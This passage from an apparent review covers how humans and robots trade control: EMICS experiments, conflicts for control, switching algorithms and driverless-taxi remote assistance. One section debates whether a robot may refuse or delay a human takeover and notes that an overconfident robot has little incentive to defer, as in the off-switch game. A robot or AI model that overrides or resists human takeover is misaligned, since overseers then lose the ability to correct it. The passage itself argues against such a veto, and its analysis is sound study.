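| Workload reported by users (0–100) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches per run | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed initiative was the fastest, and the differences in finishing time were statistically significant. But EMICS made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and none for four of the 16 people. That may be too few to account for a saving of 44 seconds. Practice may also explain the saving, because everyone had driven the same course before.

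People couldn't switch in the robot-initiative runs, so having learned when to switch can't have helped them there. They could still have become better at driving and at the cards through practice. The lower workload may also reflect reassurance. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "at least" do "something meaningful".

### The same software in a real building

The second experiment was a fairer comparison because each of its 12 participants tried all three methods, in varying order. From another room, they drove a real robot through a corridor and offices at the University of Birmingham, as if searching a damaged building. At each of three places they had to find a hazard sign and a victim, represented by a stuffed meerkat if living or a teddy bear if dead. When they left each place, they sketched the victim, the hazard and the robot's route on a floor plan.

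Most of the difficulties came from the building. Shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and one office had weak Wi-Fi. The researchers also placed a box, missing from the robot's map, in the entrance to an office.

| Real robot, averages | Teleoperation | Human initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
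| Time spent sketching | 60.3 s | 54.0 s | 54.8 s |
| Errors in the sketches | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| Workload reported by users (0–100) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches per run | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human initiative was clearly faster than teleoperation. Mixed initiative fell in between, and its finishing time did not differ significantly from either. These results are good evidence for letting people trade control, but they don't show that the software should also be able to.

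In both experiments, people who had sole control over switching modes switched nine or ten times per run, contrary to the finding that operators rarely change modes. They had trained at length, and the tasks gave them obvious reasons to switch. They probably didn't switch only to improve performance. In the simulation, people who switched often under human initiative also did so under mixed initiative, and more switching was not associated with better results.

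### Conflict for control

On the real robot, the operator and the software sometimes kept reversing each other's switches, which Chiou and colleagues call a *conflict for control*. For example, an operator who had reached the middle of an office might drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. EMICS would detect that the robot was no longer moving towards its destination and switch to self-driving, and the operator, who hadn't finished, would switch back. This also happened when operators manoeuvred slowly past the box.

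The operator had in effect changed the goal, but EMICS still measured progress towards the point on the map. In the simulation, people had little reason to leave the planned route, so the problem hardly arose.

EMICS announced each switch with an alarm, a synthetic voice and a message on the screen, but only after control had changed. It also waited a couple of seconds after each switch before it could make another. This wait was too short to prevent the conflicts, because reading a sign takes longer.

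Mixed initiative led to six more switches per run than human initiative. EMICS made 3.4 of the extra switches and people made the other 2.6 or so, which fits the pattern of reversals. Runs in which EMICS switched more often also took longer. The conflicts may have slowed people down, or EMICS may have switched control more often for people who were already slow.

Participants generally trusted EMICS but sometimes found it intrusive, and some thought it unnecessary because switching by hand was easy. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) likewise warns that systems that often override people without clear justification can frustrate them and erode their trust.

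Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should take more account of context. A robot can show the largest possible shortfall in speed because its operator is looking at cards, or because it is stuck and its operator is trying to free it. Taking over would help in the first case but get in the way in the second. They also propose negotiation instead of immediate override. An operator could refuse to give up control in the middle of a manoeuvre, while the software could require a switch in a critical situation and would also give its reasons.

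### Fewer fights

Several later systems have reduced these conflicts. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) adds information about the operator's attention and intentions to EMICS, and ranks the switching rules by importance. This version had fewer conflicts, switches and collisions than the original.

That framework still infers what the operator wants. Negotiation gives the operator a say before control changes. In a comparison with EMICS, software that negotiated each switch also avoided conflicts, and operators found it less intrusive. More recently, household robots have negotiated with people in ordinary language about who should do each step of a job. This can settle the division of work before the work starts, but it doesn't help much when an operator has half a second to decide.

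Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tried to avoid disagreements by switching control before trouble began. Their software divided the robot's route into stretches and chose for each one the controller that had done better in similar conditions. The 14 participants with usable data drove a simulated robot with this software and with EMICS. They knew that neither they nor the software had the final say, and said "conflict" whenever they had to overrule the software.

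| Averages | EMICS | Predictive software |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the participant | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Time to finish | 170.9 s | 177.8 s |
| Time under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time in a second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

Nine people preferred the predictive software, four had no preference and one preferred EMICS. The robot did not finish faster with it, and people responded more slowly in the second task, probably because they had to drive more. The researchers also gave the predictive software an advantage it wouldn't have in an unfamiliar building by telling it in advance what kind of difficulty each stretch contained.

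Fewer conflicts mean that people agreed with the software more often, or at least objected less. The participant who preferred EMICS said that its "silly mistakes" were easy to spot, whereas the predictive software might make smarter ones that were harder to detect. If so, people could miss errors even when there are few conflicts, so a designer also has to check whether the switches were correct.

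Telling people what the robot intends may prevent some disagreements. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), a study of shared control, assistance that conveyed the robot's intent increased agreement between human and robot. In one complex scenario, assistance without this information led to more disagreement than no assistance. Ten participants preferred the version that showed the robot's intent, and one preferred each of the other two versions. In traded control, the robot would have to convey its intent before the switch, because an operator who learns it afterward may already be resisting the robot.

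### Do people come to trust a robot that takes control?

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, followed 20 people through five runs each in a simulated disaster site. Half used human initiative and half used mixed initiative. After every run, participants rated their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other.

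| Average rating out of 5, first run → fifth run | Human initiative | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 → 4.55 | 4.60 → 4.90 |
| Trust in oneself | 4.15 → 4.70 | 3.75 → 4.50 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 → 4.70 | 4.15 → 4.80 |

Ratings rose under both mixed and human initiative, but only the increases under mixed initiative were statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly overall, and with ten people in each, the study can't show that mixed initiative builds more trust. It does suggest that people can get used to a robot that takes the controls. In the mixed-initiative group, people who reported a better shared understanding also made fewer switches and finished sooner.

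The researchers also measured *locus of control*, which is how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. Under human initiative, people who believed this more strongly trusted the robot less. The researchers found no such link under mixed initiative. They suggest that a robot that acts by itself seems more like a collaborator than a tool, and gives people more chance to see what it can do. Nobody in the study strongly believed that outside forces control events, so the study provides little evidence about people who do.

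### Two hundred searchers

With many robots, the operator can't supervise every switch. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009), people managed 200 simulated robots searching for five missing hikers. Items from the hikers' backpacks were scattered around the hikers as clues, along with hundreds of irrelevant objects. The robots displayed each object they found on the screen, and the human decided whether it was a clue.

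A robot's level of autonomy here meant how much of the search it organised itself. It could choose areas to sweep, search closely around a clue, or cover an assigned area and wait for orders. The researchers compared letting the robots set the level, letting the human set it, and letting both change it. When both could change it, the robots chose new areas when idle and gathered around each confirmed clue, but the human could send them elsewhere.

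In a first experiment with 12 people, the choice made no significant difference to finding the hikers. For a second experiment with 18 people, the researchers slowed the robots down and made them more likely to miss things.

| Second experiment | Robots set the level | Human sets the level | Both can set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of a successful search | Lowest | Second | Highest, about 57% |
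| Hikers found | Fewest | Most, roughly equal | Most, roughly equal |
| Area covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Time robots stood idle | None | 18% | None |
| Simulator steps before the human judged a find | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The robots covered the most ground when they worked on their own, but they didn't concentrate on likely places. When the human had to direct everything, robots stood idle waiting for orders, and the human fell behind in judging finds. Mixed initiative avoided much of both problems. But this result depends partly on changes Hardin and Goodrich made between the experiments so that the robots' simple sweeps would succeed less often and human judgement would matter more. They acknowledge that these changes made the simulation less realistic.

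According to one study, mixed initiative needs three conditions. The human and the robots must be good at different things, the robots must be able to make progress without waiting, and the human must be able to understand and redirect many of them quickly. People in the experiment still wasted some of the robots' time, for example by sending distant robots to a place that closer ones could have searched.

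A mistake of that kind matters less with 200 robots than with one. While the human moved one group, the rest kept searching. When Chiou and colleagues' operators fought EMICS for control of a single robot, no other robot was doing the task.

### May a robot refuse a human takeover?

The negotiation that Chiou and colleagues propose would let the software insist on control in a critical situation. This conflicts with an established principle of human-centred automation, summarised by Jiang and Odom, that the human has final authority and only the human can decide when and how the automation changes. Jiang and Odom contrast this principle with Moray and colleagues' argument that the automation must have final authority over decisions and actions when time is critical.

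The best reason to let the robot refuse a takeover is that people need time to take over well, as the driving studies found. If a car is halfway through swerving around a child, a passenger who grabs the wheel could steer it back towards the child. People can also take over by accident, for example by bumping the joystick with an elbow.

People often make mistakes too. Jiang and Odom cite research that attributes half of disaster robots' terminal failures to human error. But people were steering most of those robots, so the figure doesn't show that software would have failed less often or could recognise a bad takeover.

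The best reason not to let the robot refuse a takeover is that it would be relying on the same sensors and the same idea of the goal that may have made the takeover necessary. If its camera can't see a hand in the arm's path, the robot has no evidence that the operator is right to intervene. EMICS made a similar mistake when it treated an operator who was reading a sign as failing to make progress. As in the off-switch game, an overconfident robot would also have little incentive to defer. It would also be unfair to blame an operator for an accident after the robot had refused to give them control.

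Much therefore depends on whether the software can distinguish a mistaken takeover from a justified one. This is easiest when the goal is simple and undisputed, such as not hitting a child, and much harder when the operator chooses the goal and may have just changed it, as when moving a cup to a shelf. That difficulty is a strong argument against giving most robot arms a veto.

### Delaying a takeover without denying it

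A robot that must not refuse a takeover could still postpone it briefly, until it reaches a safe point like those in CIRRA's plans. A design for this could follow four rules:

1. When the operator presses the takeover button once, the robot moves to the nearest safe point and shows how many seconds are left.
2. A second press transfers control immediately, even if that means spilling something.
3. The designers set a maximum delay that the robot can't extend. Otherwise, it could refuse a takeover by postponing it again and again.
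4. The emergency stop is a separate button and has no delay.

Even a short delay can be dangerous. An arm that moves at 25 centimetres per second travels half a metre in two seconds, so it should slow down while the operator waits. A frightened operator may also forget the second press. Designers would have to test the scheme with people under pressure, and leave out the delay for robots that work close to people.

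The human and the robot need not have equal rights to switch control. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the human can take control without the robot's agreement, but control passes to the robot only if both agree. This rule would have stopped EMICS from taking the controls while someone was reading a sign. But it would also stop a robot from taking over from an operator who had fallen asleep, and the need to take over in such cases is one of the best reasons for mixed initiative. Designers could allow for this by letting the robot take over if the operator doesn't answer a request within a set time, as long as the request is hard to miss.

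The human's right to override is also less useful when the human isn't paying attention. The model in that paper includes the operator's tendency to intervene, because an alert operator steps in early when the robot does badly, while a tired or trusting one may wait longer.

Operators could settle some of these questions before the work starts. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a review that also covers software agents, recommends letting users constrain a system's choices without specifying every action. It adds that a more autonomous system should still respect the limits the user has chosen. For example, an operator could let a robot arm take over if it gets no answer within five seconds, but only to put down what it is holding.

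## How can the right moment to switch be calculated?

EMICS switched control when the robot fell too far behind, without checking whether the other controller would do any better. To time a switch well, software has to compare what would probably happen with and without it, and weigh the difference against the trouble of switching. Some researchers make this comparison with a model of the human, the robot and the task. Others record successful runs and call the human when the robot's plans no longer resemble them.

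### Is a switch worth its cost?

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models switching by adapting a security game in which two opponents keep seizing the same system. In the adapted version, the players are the human and the robot, and they have the same goal. At every time step, each can ask for a switch or do nothing.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to a shelf. Let $D$ be the expected future loss if the robot keeps control, minus the expected future loss if the human has it. The loss could include delay, effort and spilled drinks. If $D$ is positive, the human would do better. Switching adds a loss of $h$ for the human, such as the attention it takes, and $a$ for the robot, such as the risk of a bad transition. If the human tries to override the robot without its agreement, the attempt succeeds with probability $p$.

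Compared with leaving the robot in control, an override changes the expected cost by $h - pD$. The attempt adds $h$ even if it fails, but the cost falls by $D$ only if it succeeds. An agreed switch changes the cost by $h + a - D$, because it always succeeds but the robot's request adds $a$. If the robot asks and the human does nothing, the request still adds $a$ and the robot stays in control, so this is never the best choice.

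With $h = 2$ and $a = 1$, the results are:

| $p$ | $D$ | No switch | Override | Agreed switch | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | No switch |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | −1.2 | −1 | Override |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | −2.8 | −3 | Agreed switch |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | No switch |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | Agreed switch |

When overrides usually work, the human should simply take over if the gain is moderate. If the gain is large, even a 20% chance of failure is too expensive, and it is worth paying for the robot's agreement. When overrides rarely work, the human shouldn't try one at all. The dividing line is

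$$p^{*} = \frac{h}{h+a}$$

which is 2/3 in this example. Comparing the three options directly gives the full rule:

| | $p$ at or above $p^{*}$ | $p$ below $p^{*}$ |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | $D < h/p$ | $D < h + a$ |
| Override | $D$ from $h/p$ to $a/(1-p)$ | Never |
| Agreed switch | $D > a/(1-p)$ | $D > h + a$ |

Banik and Hovakimyan's published rule differs when $p$ is low. For every value of $p$, it keeps the robot in control whenever $D$ is below $h/p$. For $p = 0.3$ that limit is 6.7, so at $D = 4$ the robot carries on, although an agreed switch would save 1. Their proof compares each of the other options with an override, but does not compare doing nothing with an agreed switch. The mistake affects the operators who most need a request from the robot, because a low $p$ means they are unlikely to take control by themselves.

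### Giving control back

Control returns to the robot only if both agree. This switch changes the expected cost by $D + h + a$, so it lowers that cost only if $D$ is below $-(h+a)$, which is −3 in the example.

With $p = 0.8$, the human should take over once $D$ reaches 2.5, but the robot should get control back only when $D$ falls below −3. Between these values, whoever has control should keep it. Engineers call such a gap a *hysteresis band*. A thermostat has one too, so that it doesn't turn the boiler on and off at every tiny change in temperature. If switching carried no penalty, both limits would be 0, and control could change hands whenever the human's and the robot's prospects were nearly equal.

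### Where does the cost difference come from?

To find $D$, the software works backwards from the end of the task. It calculates the final cost under each controller, then the best choice one step earlier, and so on. This takes too much computation for a robot with many possible positions, so Banik and Hovakimyan also solve a simpler case in which each controller follows a fixed formula for correcting errors and all costs grow with the square of the error.

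In one example, the human removes 9% of the error at each step and the robot removes 6%. A step costs 1.2 times the squared error under the human and 1.0 times under the robot. If one of them kept control of a very long task that began with an error of 1, the total costs would be

$$\text{human: } \frac{1.2}{1-0.91^2} \approx 6.98 \qquad \text{robot: } \frac{1.0}{1-0.94^2} \approx 8.59$$

The human is therefore the better choice early in the task, but the robot is better near the end because too few steps remain for the benefits of the human's faster corrections to outweigh their drawbacks.

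With this shortcut, the switching costs also grow with the square of the error, so in this example the error cancels out of the comparison and the best moment depends only on the time step. The robot would ask for help at the same step whether it was 1 centimetre off course or 20. With more dimensions, such as a car's position in its lane and its heading, the decision can depend on the kind of error. The assumption about switching costs is also hard to defend, because an operator who has to leave another robot to help this one loses about the same amount of time however large the error is.

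### A three-second descent

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* tests the method entirely in simulation, on a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that has to descend to a target height. The simulated human corrected the height quickly at a high cost, and the simulated robot corrected it slowly at a lower cost. The switching costs were 0.3 and 0.2, so $p^{*}$ was 0.6. The researchers chose $p$ by hand: 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last eight.

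| Average of 1,000 descents | Total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human whenever the error exceeds a limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's alone and 11% lower than the robot's alone. (The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match its table.) Switching based on the size of the error led to a higher cost than never switching, so programs that react only to poor performance, as EMICS does, may have the same problem. The paper attributes the higher cost to unnecessary switches, but this method switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so bad timing is a more likely explanation.

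The description of the results also conflicts with the theory. In that description, the human tries to override the robot early in the descent, when $p$ was 0.3. This is below the paper's limit of 0.6, so an override without the robot's agreement can't have been the optimal choice then.

In a second simulation, Banik and Hovakimyan had a car return to the middle of its lane at 15 metres per second. Compared with automation alone, Flip-Team reduced the worst-case cost by 18.7%, and leaving the human in control throughout reduced it by 17.6%. Choosing when to switch therefore added only 1.1 percentage points to the reduction.

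Both tests lasted three seconds, divided into steps of a tenth of a second, and a successful takeover moved control to the human by the next step. The average driver in the takeover studies would have only just touched the controls by the end of the test.

### What does $p$ measure?

The papers on this method give $p$ different meanings. In *Flip-Team* it is the chance that an attempted override works, which depends on things like delays in the interface. In the quadrotor paper it is the chance that the human uses the right to override, which depends on things like trust and attention. An earlier version, *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), suggests that $p$ reflects a mismatch between what the human and the robot want. It adds that nobody can measure $p$ directly and that $p$ may vary with the situation and over time.

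These differences matter when estimating $p$. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* proposes counting how often the human overrides at a given step and dividing by the number of runs in which they had the opportunity. Suppose an operator overrides the robot at step 10 in two runs out of 100, because the robot was doing well in the other 98. The estimate is 0.02, even if both overrides worked perfectly. With $h = 2$, the limit $h/p$ would be 100, and the software would treat overriding as almost never worthwhile. To estimate the chance that an override works, the researchers would have to divide successful attempts by all attempts.

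They haven't yet fitted $p$ to real operators. The costs are also hard to know in advance. In *Shared Autonomy*, a demonstration by Banik and Hovakimyan, the software instead learns the value of each controller from records of past interaction. In their preliminary results, this did better than leaving either the human or the robot in control throughout.

Such records would also have to show how well the human performs. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. They tended to step in when the robot had stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of long-term value. Software designed on the assumption that the human always does better will request help too often.

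### Learning what normal work looks like

Tang and Zhi's AutoIntervene system needs no costs and no model of the human. It uses recordings of successful runs to check whether the policy's next movements suit the scene. This addresses a common failure in policies that plan many movements at once. If the gripper misses a cup, the policy may continue smoothly through the lifting and carrying movements with an empty gripper.

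For each moment of the successful runs, the software stores the camera images paired with the movements that followed. While the robot works, the software compares the current images and the policy's next 40 movements with these pairs. The comparison has two parts.

*Visual support* measures how familiar the scene looks. A network turns each image into a vector, and the software calculates the similarity between the present vector $e_t^{(c)}$ from camera $c$ and the stored vector $e_m^{(c)}$ from moment $m$:

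$$s_t(m) = \min_{c}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(e_t^{(c)}, e_m^{(c)}\big)$$

The robot has one camera overhead and one on each wrist. Taking the lowest of the three similarities means a good match from above can't hide a bad match at the gripper.

*Action risk* measures how unusual the proposed movements are for such a scene. For each arm $g$, the software calculates

$$d_{t,g}(m) = \left\lVert \frac{A_t^{(g)} - A_m^{(g)}}{\sigma_g} \right\rVert$$

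where $A_t^{(g)}$ is the proposed movement, $A_m^{(g)}$ is the recorded one, and $\sigma_g$ is the usual variation in that arm's movements. It first selects the 16 stored moments that look most like the present. From these it takes, for each arm, the three with the most similar movements and averages their distances. The arm with the larger average sets the risk, so a well-behaved left arm can't compensate for a right arm that is doing something strange.

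### Nearby steps or the whole task?

The same scene can require different movements at different times. A gripper hovers over a cup just before grasping it and again just after putting it down. If the software searched every recording while the robot was carrying out the task, it could match a robot about to grasp the cup with a recording of one about to leave it, and accept the wrong movement.

While the robot has control, AutoIntervene searches only nearby steps in 16 recordings. It finds the best match in each recording and then looks no more than 40 steps ahead. The search windows can only move forward.

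After a human has steered the robot, the software searches all of the recordings of successful runs, because the operator may have finished or undone some steps. It keeps generating the policy's movements in the background and gives control back to the policy when those movements match some stage of a successful run.

The forward-moving windows also help to detect when a robot keeps repeating itself. Tang and Zhi lowered an object so that it looked almost the same on camera but the gripper kept missing it. As the robot kept trying, the windows moved on until they reached the end of the recordings, which prompted the software to call the human. This happened in all ten runs, compared with only 30% of runs when the windows were fixed in place.

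### Separate thresholds

The software still needs limits on how much risk to accept. Tang and Zhi set aside six successful demonstrations, ran the same comparison on them, and used the spread of the scores to set these limits. They did this separately for each direction, because searching the whole task gives different scores from searching nearby steps.

| | Robot has control | Human has control |
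|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable visual support | Above the lowest 5% of normal scores | Above the lowest 30% |
| Highest acceptable action risk | Below the highest 5% | Below the highest 30% |
| Control changes after | Two rejected plans in a row | Two accepted plans in a row |
| Checks per second | 5 | 30 |

The robot needs a higher score to regain control than to keep it. If the demonstrations gave 1,000 visual scores, for example, the robot would keep control as long as its score was at least about the 50th lowest. To take control back from a human, it would need to reach about the 300th lowest.

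People still choose the percentages, and these don't directly give the number of false alarms. While the robot has control, between 5% and 10% of normal checks would fail at least one of the two tests. If failures were independent, two failed checks in a row would occur roughly every 20 to 80 seconds. They are not independent in practice, so designers have to measure false alarms on whole runs. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also finds that results for robots that ask for help depend heavily on calibration and the choice of threshold.

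Control can return to the robot abruptly, because at 30 checks per second, two plans can be accepted within a tenth of a second. An operator who wants to keep steering for a reason not in the recordings, such as moving the cup to a different shelf, could end up in conflict with the robot over control, as happened with EMICS.

### Fewer, longer takeovers

Separate thresholds were not new. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, used them to reduce the number of interruptions. They measured the burden on the human as

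$$B = L\,C + N$$

where $C$ is the number of switches, $N$ is the number of actions the human performs, and $L$ is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Suppose a person has to perform 20 actions and each switch takes as long as five. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, for a burden of 120. Two takeovers of ten actions each involve four switches, for a burden of 40.

The software learns to predict how much the robot's next action would differ from the human's. It calls the human when the predicted difference is large. Once the human is steering, it compares the two actions directly and returns control to the robot only when the difference is much smaller than the one that triggered the call.

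The researchers tested the method on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, with ten attempts for each method compared. An older method, SafeDAgger, used the same prediction but a single threshold for switching control in both directions.

| Totals for ten attempts | Successes | Switches | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger, one threshold | 2 | 53 | 34 |
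| LazyDAgger, two thresholds | 8 | 21 | 43 |

With one threshold, the robot took control back before the human had finished getting it past the difficult part. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds, and with it the human did slightly more of the work but switched much less often. By the formula, LazyDAgger burdens the human less whenever a switch takes more than about 28% as long as one action, which is nearly always the case.

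*RND-DAgger*, by contrast, uses one threshold and a waiting period. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, wanted to avoid comparing the robot's actions with the human's, because people often do the same thing in different ways. Their method measures only how unfamiliar the situation is. It uses a network with fixed random settings and trains a second network to reproduce its output on the training data:

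$$m_t = \lVert f_{\text{target}}(s_t) - f_{\text{predictor}}(s_t) \rVert^2$$

The second network imitates the first well in familiar situations $s_t$ and badly in new ones. The human gets control when the imitation error $m_t$ rises above a threshold, and keeps it until the error has stayed below that threshold for a set number of moments.

In a simulated car race, this method switched 368 times during training, compared with 3,437 times for a version of LazyDAgger, and the resulting drivers were about equally good. But in a simulated running task, it switched more than twice as often as LazyDAgger. In another race, with a real person as the expert, it did about as well as letting the person decide when to step in, and it took much less of the person's time because nobody had to watch the car continuously.

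### Twenty runs with a box lid

Tang and Zhi adapted both methods to their robot and compared them with AutoIntervene on opening the lid of a box. In ten runs, they moved the box by 5 centimetres, which made the robot miss. The software had to call the human no later than three seconds after the failed grasp, then return control to the robot once the human had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. In ten normal runs, it had to avoid calling the human. Unfinished runs ended after 60 seconds or five rounds of switching.

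| | Needed takeovers that happened | Takeovers that were needed | Needed returns that happened | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, short wait | 80% | 16% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, long wait | 80% | 16% | 75% | 90% |
| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 90% | 100% | 56% | 0% |

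RND-DAgger's single threshold made control flip back and forth. The 16% fits eight useful takeovers out of 50, the most possible in ten runs of five rounds each. Suppose the threshold is 10. The error rises to 10.2 and the human takes over, then falls to 9.8 and the robot gets control back. A slight change in the picture raises the error to 10.1, and the human takes over again. A longer wait delays the return to the robot, but a small rise can still reverse it. If the error had to fall below 6 before the robot regained control, the same small changes would not switch control.

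Separate thresholds are not enough by themselves, since LazyDAgger has two and still did badly. The human's actions continued to differ from the policy's during the recovery, so the software never gave control back to the robot. The quantity it measures has to return to normal once the trouble is over.

Both of AutoIntervene's scores were necessary. Without the visual support score, it missed every displaced box, because the policy still proposed its usual movements. Without the action risk score, it often returned control to the policy too early, when the scene looked right but the policy's next movement was still wrong.

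The explanation for the flipping is more convincing than the exact size of AutoIntervene's lead. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and the test used only one task and one kind of disturbance. LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger also ran on a robot and policy they were not designed for.

### What the robot learns from a takeover

A well-timed takeover also produces useful training data, because it shows how to recover from a mistake that the policy really makes. RLIF learned from the moment at which people stepped in. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use both the moment and the correction. Their system, Sirius, trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to imitate recorded actions, but gives each one a weight $w$:

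$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

In Sirius, a person watches throughout and decides when to step in, because the researchers wanted the task to succeed every time. Sirius gives the human's corrections a high weight. It gives the robot's actions just before a takeover a low weight, since the human evidently thought something was going wrong.

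AutoIntervene automatically decides when the human takes and returns control. After each round of work, it adds the human's corrections from successful runs to the training data and retrains the policy, drawing a third of the examples from the new corrections. Tang and Zhi compared this with a version in which the operator decided when to switch, and with recording ten more complete demonstrations. They used seven tasks for a two-armed robot, including folding a towel, sorting toy plants and packing a box. They then ran each policy 25 times on each task without human help.

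| Average of seven tasks | Success rate | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Manual switching, one round | 45.7% | 78 s |
| Manual switching, two rounds | 68.6% | 180 s |
| AutoIntervene, one round | 59.4% | 66 s |
| AutoIntervene, two rounds | 80.0% | 123 s |

Corrections were much more efficient than further demonstrations, because most of each demonstration covers things the robot can already do. Tang and Zhi think manual switching did worse for a similar reason, as operators tended to keep control for a while after the robot had recovered. An operator who handed back control sooner might narrow the gap.

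After two rounds, AutoIntervene had a higher success rate than manual switching on five of the seven tasks and trailed by one attempt out of 25 on each of the other two. On two longer tasks, three rounds with AutoIntervene raised the success rate from 28% to 88% and from 8% to 48%. These results measure how well the policy performed after training on the corrections, not how often the human and robot together finished the job while the software was switching between them.

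### Who is ready to take over?

Each method depends on something that may not hold outside the laboratory.

| Method | Calls the human when | Assumes | Can go wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | The expected saving exceeds the cost of switching | Known costs, a known $p$ and a shared goal | The estimates are wrong, or human and robot want different things |
| LazyDAgger | The robot would probably act differently from the human | The task can pause during a switch | There are several good ways to do the job |
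| RND-DAgger | The situation looks unfamiliar | A human can take control at once | Something new but harmless appears |
| AutoIntervene | The scene or the planned movement is unlike successful runs | Recordings of the same task, and an operator at the controls | The robot does a familiar job that the human no longer wants |

The last case matters for a robot whose goals can change. If the operator now wants the cup in the sink, a robot that takes it to the shelf will still match the recordings, so AutoIntervene will not call anyone. Flip-Team could in principle detect the problem, because the wrong destination would raise the cost of leaving the robot in control, but only if someone has entered the new goal into the software.

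All four methods account poorly for whether the human is ready to take over. In Flip-Team, a slow or distracted operator can raise $h$ or lower $p$, but a successful switch still takes effect at the next step. LazyDAgger counts the time a switch takes as a burden on the human, but assumes that the robot and its surroundings can wait. AutoIntervene's aligned leader arms save time at the switch but give the operator no information about why the grasp failed. Biré and colleagues acknowledge that an immediate takeover may be impossible or dangerous, and suggest predicting trouble early enough to warn the human.

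Suppose an arm will hit a vase in five seconds and the operator needs eight to get ready. A calculation that assumes an instant switch will find a large $D$ and call the human, who will arrive three seconds too late. To allow for the delay, the software would have to predict the cost difference at the time when the operator can act. If the operator needs $\tau$ seconds, it should ask for an agreed switch at time $t$ when

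$$D_{t+\tau} > h + a$$

It would also need an option for the seconds in between, such as stopping the arm at once, which would save the vase. Neither Flip-Team nor AutoIntervene compares stopping with switching.

Some newer methods give the robot other options before a human takes over. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot can ask about an unclear instruction, and it requests physical correction only when its policy can't produce a suitable movement. This method needed less human intervention than either of the two it was compared with. In *UniIntervene* (2026), the software uses a learned score to decide when to interrupt the policy, then supplies a corrective movement. That avoids waiting for a person to get ready, but the software's correction can share the policy's mistake about what the person wants.

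## How is control traded with robots now at work?

Remote workers never take lower-level control of most driverless taxis. They answer a question or suggest a path, and the car keeps driving itself. The industry calls this *remote assistance*, which is supervisory control in this report's terms. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes from a distance, so control passes from the car to that person.

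### Advice or driving?

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information and advice. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also ruled out remote driving, but Tesla allows it as a last resort.

| | Waymo taxi | Zoox taxi | Tesla taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has lower-level control | The car | The car | The car, or in rare cases a remote person |
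| What the remote person receives | A specific question from the car | What the car sees and hears, and what it plans to do | Video, sound and data from the car |
| What the person can change | Answer the question or suggest a path | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Change the path or destination, nudge the car a short way, or drive it slowly |
| Who starts the contact | The car | The car | The car or a passenger |
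| If the link fails | The car drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over | The car can pull over by itself | Not stated, but a person may drive only if the connection passes a check |

A Waymo car requests advice when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently continue. The software sends the request to an available human agent certified for that kind of request. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime and usually resolves it before the answer arrives. If the advice comes first, the car checks it against its sensors and can use, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns to a pool and may next get a request from a different car in another city.

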